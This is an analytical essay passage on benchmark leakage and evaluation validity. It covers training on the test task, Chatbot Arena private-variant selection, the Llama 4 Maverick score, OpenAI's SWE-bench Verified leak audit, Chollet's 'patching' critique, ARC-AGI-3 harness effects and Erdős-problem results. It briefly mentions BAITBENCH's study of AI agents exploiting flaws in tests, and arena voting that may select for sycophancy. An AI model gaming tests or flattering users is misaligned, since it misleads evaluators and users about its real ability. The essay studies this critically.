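Leaks can also start with the developer. A company that wants its model to improve at school mathematics may ask contractors to write problems and solutions, and the contractors may borrow from a public benchmark. Changing only the names in a problem still leaks its answer, and changing the numbers as well still teaches the model the method. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit flaws in tests, cites work by Matton and colleagues on datasets derived from benchmarks without matching them word for word.

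Developers also commission data that covers the same skills as a benchmark without copying its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leakage and do not regard it as malpractice. But they show that it can make comparisons between models as misleading as leakage does.

They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its size and training data, they fitted

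$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

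The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test. Older models gained much more than newer ones, presumably because developers had already trained the newer models on plenty of similar material. Giving the extra training to only some of the older models recreated the original gap.

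Another experiment suggests that memorised questions are an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no significant advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so these models had apparently learned how to take multiple-choice tests.

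Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that half a kilobyte of information can greatly improve a base model's score on GSM8K. A few thousand demonstrations in a benchmark's format could have a similar effect. People who ask a chatbot such questions would benefit, but the higher score can lead a buyer to believe that one developer has a more capable base model than another, when the only difference is training on that format.

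### Votes on a public leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers can train for Chatbot Arena, even though it has no answer key to leak and users write new questions every day. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Developers can collect the prompts that the site sends to their models, and those that serve a model through their own API can keep all of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%.

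LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, a total of 38.6%.

Training on the data is also within the rules. LMArena states in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) that it shares conversations with developers who are testing unreleased models "to help them improve their models".

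To find out how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, with different shares from the Arena. They compared the results with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
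| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly replies that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Chatbot Arena, so the figure can't be used to predict how far a model would climb the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues infer from the flat MMLU scores that the gain is specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would not detect better conversation, so the model may also have become more useful to people who never visit the site.

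Developers can also use the votes to choose what to release. LMArena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous names and publishes a score only if the model comes out. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025.

Picking the best of many variants raises a score partly through luck. With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena estimates 11 points and notes that the error disappears as new votes come in. The variants may also have different true scores. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, and its lead will last as new votes come in.

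This explains much of the dispute over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve and that the result depends entirely on the width the researchers chose. It also reports that private testing of identical models makes almost no difference. Neither calculation measures how much Meta's 27 variants differed, which only Meta and LMArena could work out.

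Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069. As LMArena says, a difference of 17 points is within the margin of error. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer who could keep only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model "is a good thing", which is true if the site's voters want what other users want. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters tended to favour agreeable answers, even when the user's claim was invalid, so choosing a model by their votes could also select for sycophancy.

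LMArena says that any developer may test several variants. It now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which addresses the problem of lucky scores. Willison was disappointed that the site's first response ignored the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants, which he thinks encourage developers to game the ranking.

The best-known example is Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta launched it in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*. Meta released a different model to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then published over 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Its answers were longer,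 with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The released version ranked below several older models, and a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its customised version experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

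It is not publicly known whether Meta trained the experimental version on votes from the site. Meta could have got a similar result with its own raters if they liked the same style. The high score therefore doesn't prove leakage, but it also didn't show how well the model that people could download would perform.

### How researchers look for leaks

A developer can search its training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but a company with millions of user conversations has a much harder job. A search for identical text misses paraphrases. Balloccu and colleagues add that researchers surround test questions with instructions, shorten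 them or deliberately alter them, so a company would struggle to filter them out even if it tried.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file. Developers can exclude any document containing the string from training data, and outsiders can test whether a model assigns it an unusually high probability. Neither method works if a user copies a question into a chat without the string.

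People who can't see a model's training data can give the model the first few words of a test question and ask it to complete the rest. A word-for-word completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. A failure proves little, because some products block output that closely matches their training text, and a model can benefit from training on a question without being able to reproduce it.

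Freshly written parallel tests measure the inflation directly. If a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on new questions of equal difficulty, then the first formula gives

$$\ell=\frac{0.72-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.30$$

assuming that it gets every leaked question right. With 1,000 questions in each test, however, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points, which is as much as a leak of 10% would add. The new questions must also be exactly as hard as the old ones. A parallel test in the same format does not reveal training on the test task either, because practice raises both scores.

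Rewording the original questions avoids having to write new ones. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem detects a model that has memorised the answer, but not one that has learned the solution steps and can adapt them. Scores can also drop because the reworded question is harder or the format is unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed how older and newer models compared just by listing the answer options.

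Private test sets keep the questions off the web. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write the tasks and had trained reviewers grade the results, which is expensive. Outsiders cannot check a private test for errors, and its owner has to send the questions to a company's servers to test that company's model. A test also becomes less reliable if developers consult it repeatedly. *BAITBENCH* classes this problem separately because the information reaches the model through the evaluator, not the training data. If a developer tries 20 equally good variants on a private test of 500 questions and keeps the best, that variant's score will be about 4 points too high on average, even though no question has leaked.

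### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a confirmed leak in a widely used test. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 bugs from 12 open-source software projects, and hidden tests check each fix.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added this setting around that version. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

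OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the original fix and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model had been trained on, so the audit can't be used to correct any model's score.

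Faulty tests gave models trained on the leaked material a larger advantage. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the problem description never mentioned. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply that detail, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix will usually fail.

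OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, although it found some milder leaks there too.

In its audit, OpenAI notes that the problems come from public code that many developers use for training, and that they are widely discussed online. It does not attribute the leak to human feedback. Contractors who wrote code for these companies, or users who pasted the problems into a chatbot, could have added to the exposure. But public copies are enough to explain what OpenAI found, and a model's ability to recite a fix is not evidence of where the model learned it.

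## Whether training on human corrections counts as cheating

A model that recites a leaked fix had the answer in advance, but corrections from raters are harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot fails at a type of puzzle, contractors write correct answers to a few examples, and the next version succeeds. Nobody has copied a test, but the training may have fixed only the examples the contractors saw. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles for measuring machine intelligence, has argued that much of the apparent progress on known weaknesses comes from fixing individual examples this way.

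### Fixing one answer at a time

Chollet, who then worked at Google, told the physicist Sean Carroll in a June 2024 podcast interview that companies send contractors a stream of queries that a model handles badly, and the contractors supply or correct the answers. He estimated that every company training such a model employs several thousand people full-time, and he has elsewhere put the total at more than 20,000. These numbers are his own claims, but they are plausible, since leaked OpenAI documents mention projects with over 10,000 contractors.

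Chollet described a language model as an enormous curve fitted to examples, which answers well near those examples and badly far from them. Contractors can add points to the curve but can't insert a rule, so "it is virtually impossible to fix a general category of issues at once". He said early versions of GPT-4 had seen the riddle about a kilogram of steel and a kilogram of feathers so often that they also said one kilogram of steel weighed the same as two kilograms of feathers. Developers then taught the models that variation. He compared the result to a student who crams old physics exam papers, recognises each problem and puts in the new numbers without understanding the physics, though a model can train on thousands of times as many papers.

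Retesting only famous failures makes this kind of progress look larger than it is. Suppose a model fails 4,000 of 10,000 possible puzzles, and 50 of the failures become well known. Contractors fix those 50 and nothing else changes. The failure rate on the well-known puzzles drops from 100% to zero, while the rate for all 10,000 drops from 40% to 39.5%. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, so the model would get some of the 50 right on a second try without any fix.

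*Verify, Then Trust*, an October 2025 Mind Matters article, lists failures of this sort that later went away. In 2024, ChatGPT put elephants in a picture after the user had asked for none. A year later it left them out, though it still gave teeth to a woman who was supposed to have none. Models were also told that John's mother had three children, two of them called Snap and Crackle, and asked to name the third. They used to answer "Pop", after the cereal mascots, and now answer "John". One model named the bears that Russia had supposedly sent into space, while newer ones reply that there were none.

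The author credits human "Band-Aids" with all these repairs, but the only evidence is that the answers changed. Contractors may have corrected them. The changes could also have come from a better image generator, a web search, more pre-training, or articles mocking the old answers that ended up in the training text. The author also attributes ChatGPT's better mathematics to a "mixture of experts" that passes questions to separate software. Engineers use that term for a network that activates only some of its own parts for each token, not for a model that calls a calculator.

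Asking about John again can't settle the matter, so a better test would be to ask about Anna, whose father has four daughters, three of them called Spring, Summer and Autumn.

### When a correction teaches something

People learn from correction too, and nobody accuses a pupil of cheating for reading a teacher's comments. Chollet replies that people need far fewer corrections. Someone who hears why an answer is wrong can apply the explanation to every similar case. Chollet's three-year-old son designs his own Lego cars after seeing about five and handling fewer than 1,000 bricks. I think this is a good answer, but if a model needs hundreds of corrections where a child needs one, that shows it learns slowly rather than that it cheats.

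A correction that works on unseen cases is also hard to dismiss as a patch. If both weights in the riddle can be any whole number from 1 to 100 kilograms, there are 10,000 versions of it. Contractors who wrote answers to 200 of them would cover 2%. A model that then got nearly all the others right would have learned to compare the weights. Chollet comes close to conceding this. He says that a model taught "the right way" will start paying attention to the numbers, but argues that it will still fail on a different riddle.

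The disagreement is therefore about how many other answers a correction improves, which varies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' half-kilobyte program for school mathematics shows that a small change can improve a whole category of answers when the model already has most of the ability. Learning a single fact affects far fewer answers. Correcting the answer about Russian bears might teach a model only that Russia sent no bears into space, or it might teach the model to check whether the event in a question ever happened. Asking how many camels France has sent into space would help show which lesson it learned.

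### What the developer is claiming

A developer can also reply that a product may use any help that works. This is right if the developer claims only that a chatbot is useful. A customer who gets a correct answer has no reason to care whether it came from pre-training, a contractor or a calculator. Chollet agrees that annotation is "very much what makes these models useful". Corrections would mislead customers only if the developer quoted a success rate on the corrected questions, because customers will ask different ones. Chollet noted that the strange answers in Google's search results in 2024 mostly came from unusual queries, which contractors are the least likely to have covered.

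A model that can solve hard problems is not necessarily a useful product. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely capable but bad at working out what the user wanted, and reported mostly negative reactions from users. This is one writer's reading of early opinions, but raters are best placed to supply knowledge of what users want.

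A claim that a model can solve new problems needs stronger evidence. Neither the model nor its raters can have seen the test questions, and the developer must specify how new the questions are. A familiar riddle with new numbers, an unfamiliar type of riddle and an open question in mathematics are all new problems, but a model that solves the first may not solve the third. If raters have corrected the model's answers to similar questions, the test is still valid, but its results only support conclusions about questions of that kind.

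Training on human corrections most undermines the claim that a system learned something without being corrected. Linguists have long argued about whether children learn grammar this way, since adults rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Brown and Hanlon (1970), in *Derivational Complexity and Order of Acquisition in Child Speech*, studied recordings of three young children talking with their parents. The parents' approval mostly depended on whether a sentence was true, not whether it was grammatical. When one girl said of her mother "He a girl", her mother replied "That's right". Another child was corrected for a grammatical sentence that called a lighthouse a farmhouse.

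Some linguists conclude that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. Others think children can work it out from what they hear, helped by parents who repeat faulty sentences in a better form. A language model that learns grammar from text could support the second view, but Warstadt and Bowman (2022) argue in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that its success bears on human learning only if the model had no advantage that children lack. A model's failure to learn grammar is harder to interpret, because models also lack things that children have, such as sight and conversation.

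A chatbot trained on human feedback doesn't meet this condition, since raters have explicitly corrected it. A base model comes closer, because it writes grammatically before any rater has judged its answers. But models train on roughly 10,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime, by Chollet's estimate. To compare models with children, researchers therefore have to limit the amount of text as well as leave out the feedback.

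Claims about reasoning need the same care. DeepSeek used no demonstrations in the reinforcement learning that trained R1-Zero to reason. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, so R1-Zero does not show that a system can learn to reason without human examples.

### Puzzles that no rater had seen

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The organisers keep some puzzles unpublished, so contractors cannot write answers to them in advance.

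Making models bigger did little to raise their scores on the ARC puzzles. According to The Decoder, GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", and OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles. Its success on the hidden puzzles shows that it could apply what it had learned to new puzzles, though only ones of a familiar type.

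The organisers responded with harder tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in which 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries. The best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles. The year's most important technique was a loop in which a program repeatedly revises its solution to each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. Early scores on the unpublished games were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported scores of up to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

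The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores on the unpublished games depended much more on this than on how hard it was set to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
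| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score also depended partly on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised it without any retraining. With those changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

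Only the Standard harness is suitable for comparing developers. The choice of harness matters less for the argument about patching, because the second harness adds memory but no information from people who know the games. Even the lower score is far too high to have come from raters correcting individual answers, unless the unpublished games leaked.

Astra's way of playing also counts against Chollet's 2024 claim that language models could not really model a situation described to them, especially in quantitative terms. Astra noted the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the exact order of its next moves, in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

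With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than a typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected people to remain more efficient. The comparison covers only experience within the game, not what Astra learned beforehand, so it doesn't address Chollet's complaint that models need far more data than a child does.

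### Proofs that nobody had

Contractors could in principle have solved ARC's games if given them, but nobody could have given a model the answer to an open problem in mathematics. AI companies now show what their models can do using problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds, many of them still unsolved.

Such claims need checking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Finding them was useful, but it was retrieval, which Chollet has never denied models can do.

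OpenAI made a stronger claim in August 2026, when it announced ten mathematical results from Astra with proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many problems it had failed to solve, how much guidance people gave, or what the failures cost.

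The research organisation Epoch AI ran its own test, which supplied the missing count of failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the most difficult and interesting of the 652 that remained unsolved. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could consult a stored collection of mathematics papers.

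Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it had to write every proof in Lean. One earlier AI proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. On the other hand, a mistake in a formal statement could make a conjecture easier to settle than the real problem. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had to write itself, and the other 50 came from an existing public library.

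By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month accounted for many of these. All the models Epoch AI had tested had training data ending in June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions. An overlooked proof in an old paper could still explain one success, but is unlikely to explain five.

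These results are the clearest evidence that patching doesn't fully explain progress, because a rater can't correct a model towards a proof that no one has. The results also conflict with Chollet's 2024 statement that language models "cannot invent anything" because they only interpolate between things they have seen. He added that models seem creative only because no human has read all their training text. But the results surprised specialists, who have read much of the relevant mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

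### Practice made to order

Developers can prepare a model for a test without giving it any of the answers. A company could build thousands of small games with hidden rules and reward the model for finishing them in few moves. It could also have mathematicians write practice theorems and use Lean, a proof checker, to grade the model's attempts.

This differs from a patch in Chollet's sense because the model has to find the solutions and then succeed on problems outside the practice set. It is still preparation for a particular kind of problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much such practice can raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, and no one can tell from an ARC-AGI-3 score how much of it Astra had. Models did very badly when the games were new and much better within months. Either purpose-built practice or rapid general progress would produce that pattern, and Sol's results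 show that poor memory also held the early scores down.

This explanation is less plausible for the Erdős problems. Practice would help a model write Lean and search for proofs, but it wouldn't supply the idea that settles a particular conjecture. For the games, the best check would be to test existing models on a new format before developers can train for it. Alberto writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that the fourth version of ARC is due in the first quarter of 2027.

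Models still depend on human work in a broader sense. Astra learned from human mathematics, and people posed the conjectures and built the checker. Mathematicians depend on earlier work in the same way, so this dependence doesn't make a result cheating.

Chollet has revised his assessment as the evidence has changed. The Decoder reports that he now treats 2024 as a turning point because researchers shifted from ever-larger pre-training to systems that adapt while working on a problem. Beam AI, a software vendor whose account is second-hand, reports that he saw genuinely new behaviour in the records of Astra's games but declined to call the model artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, whose post on Astra he reviewed before publication, takes the same position. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

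He anticipated part of this. In the 2024 interview he recommended using a language model to propose answers and a symbolic system to search among them and check them. Astra's work on the Erdős problems, where it could keep testing its proofs in Lean, resembles that arrangement. But the language model itself chose what to try, and in 2024 he said that such models could not search at all. His account of the steel and feathers may well be right for the models of that time, but it no longer fits the results as a general account of what language models can do.
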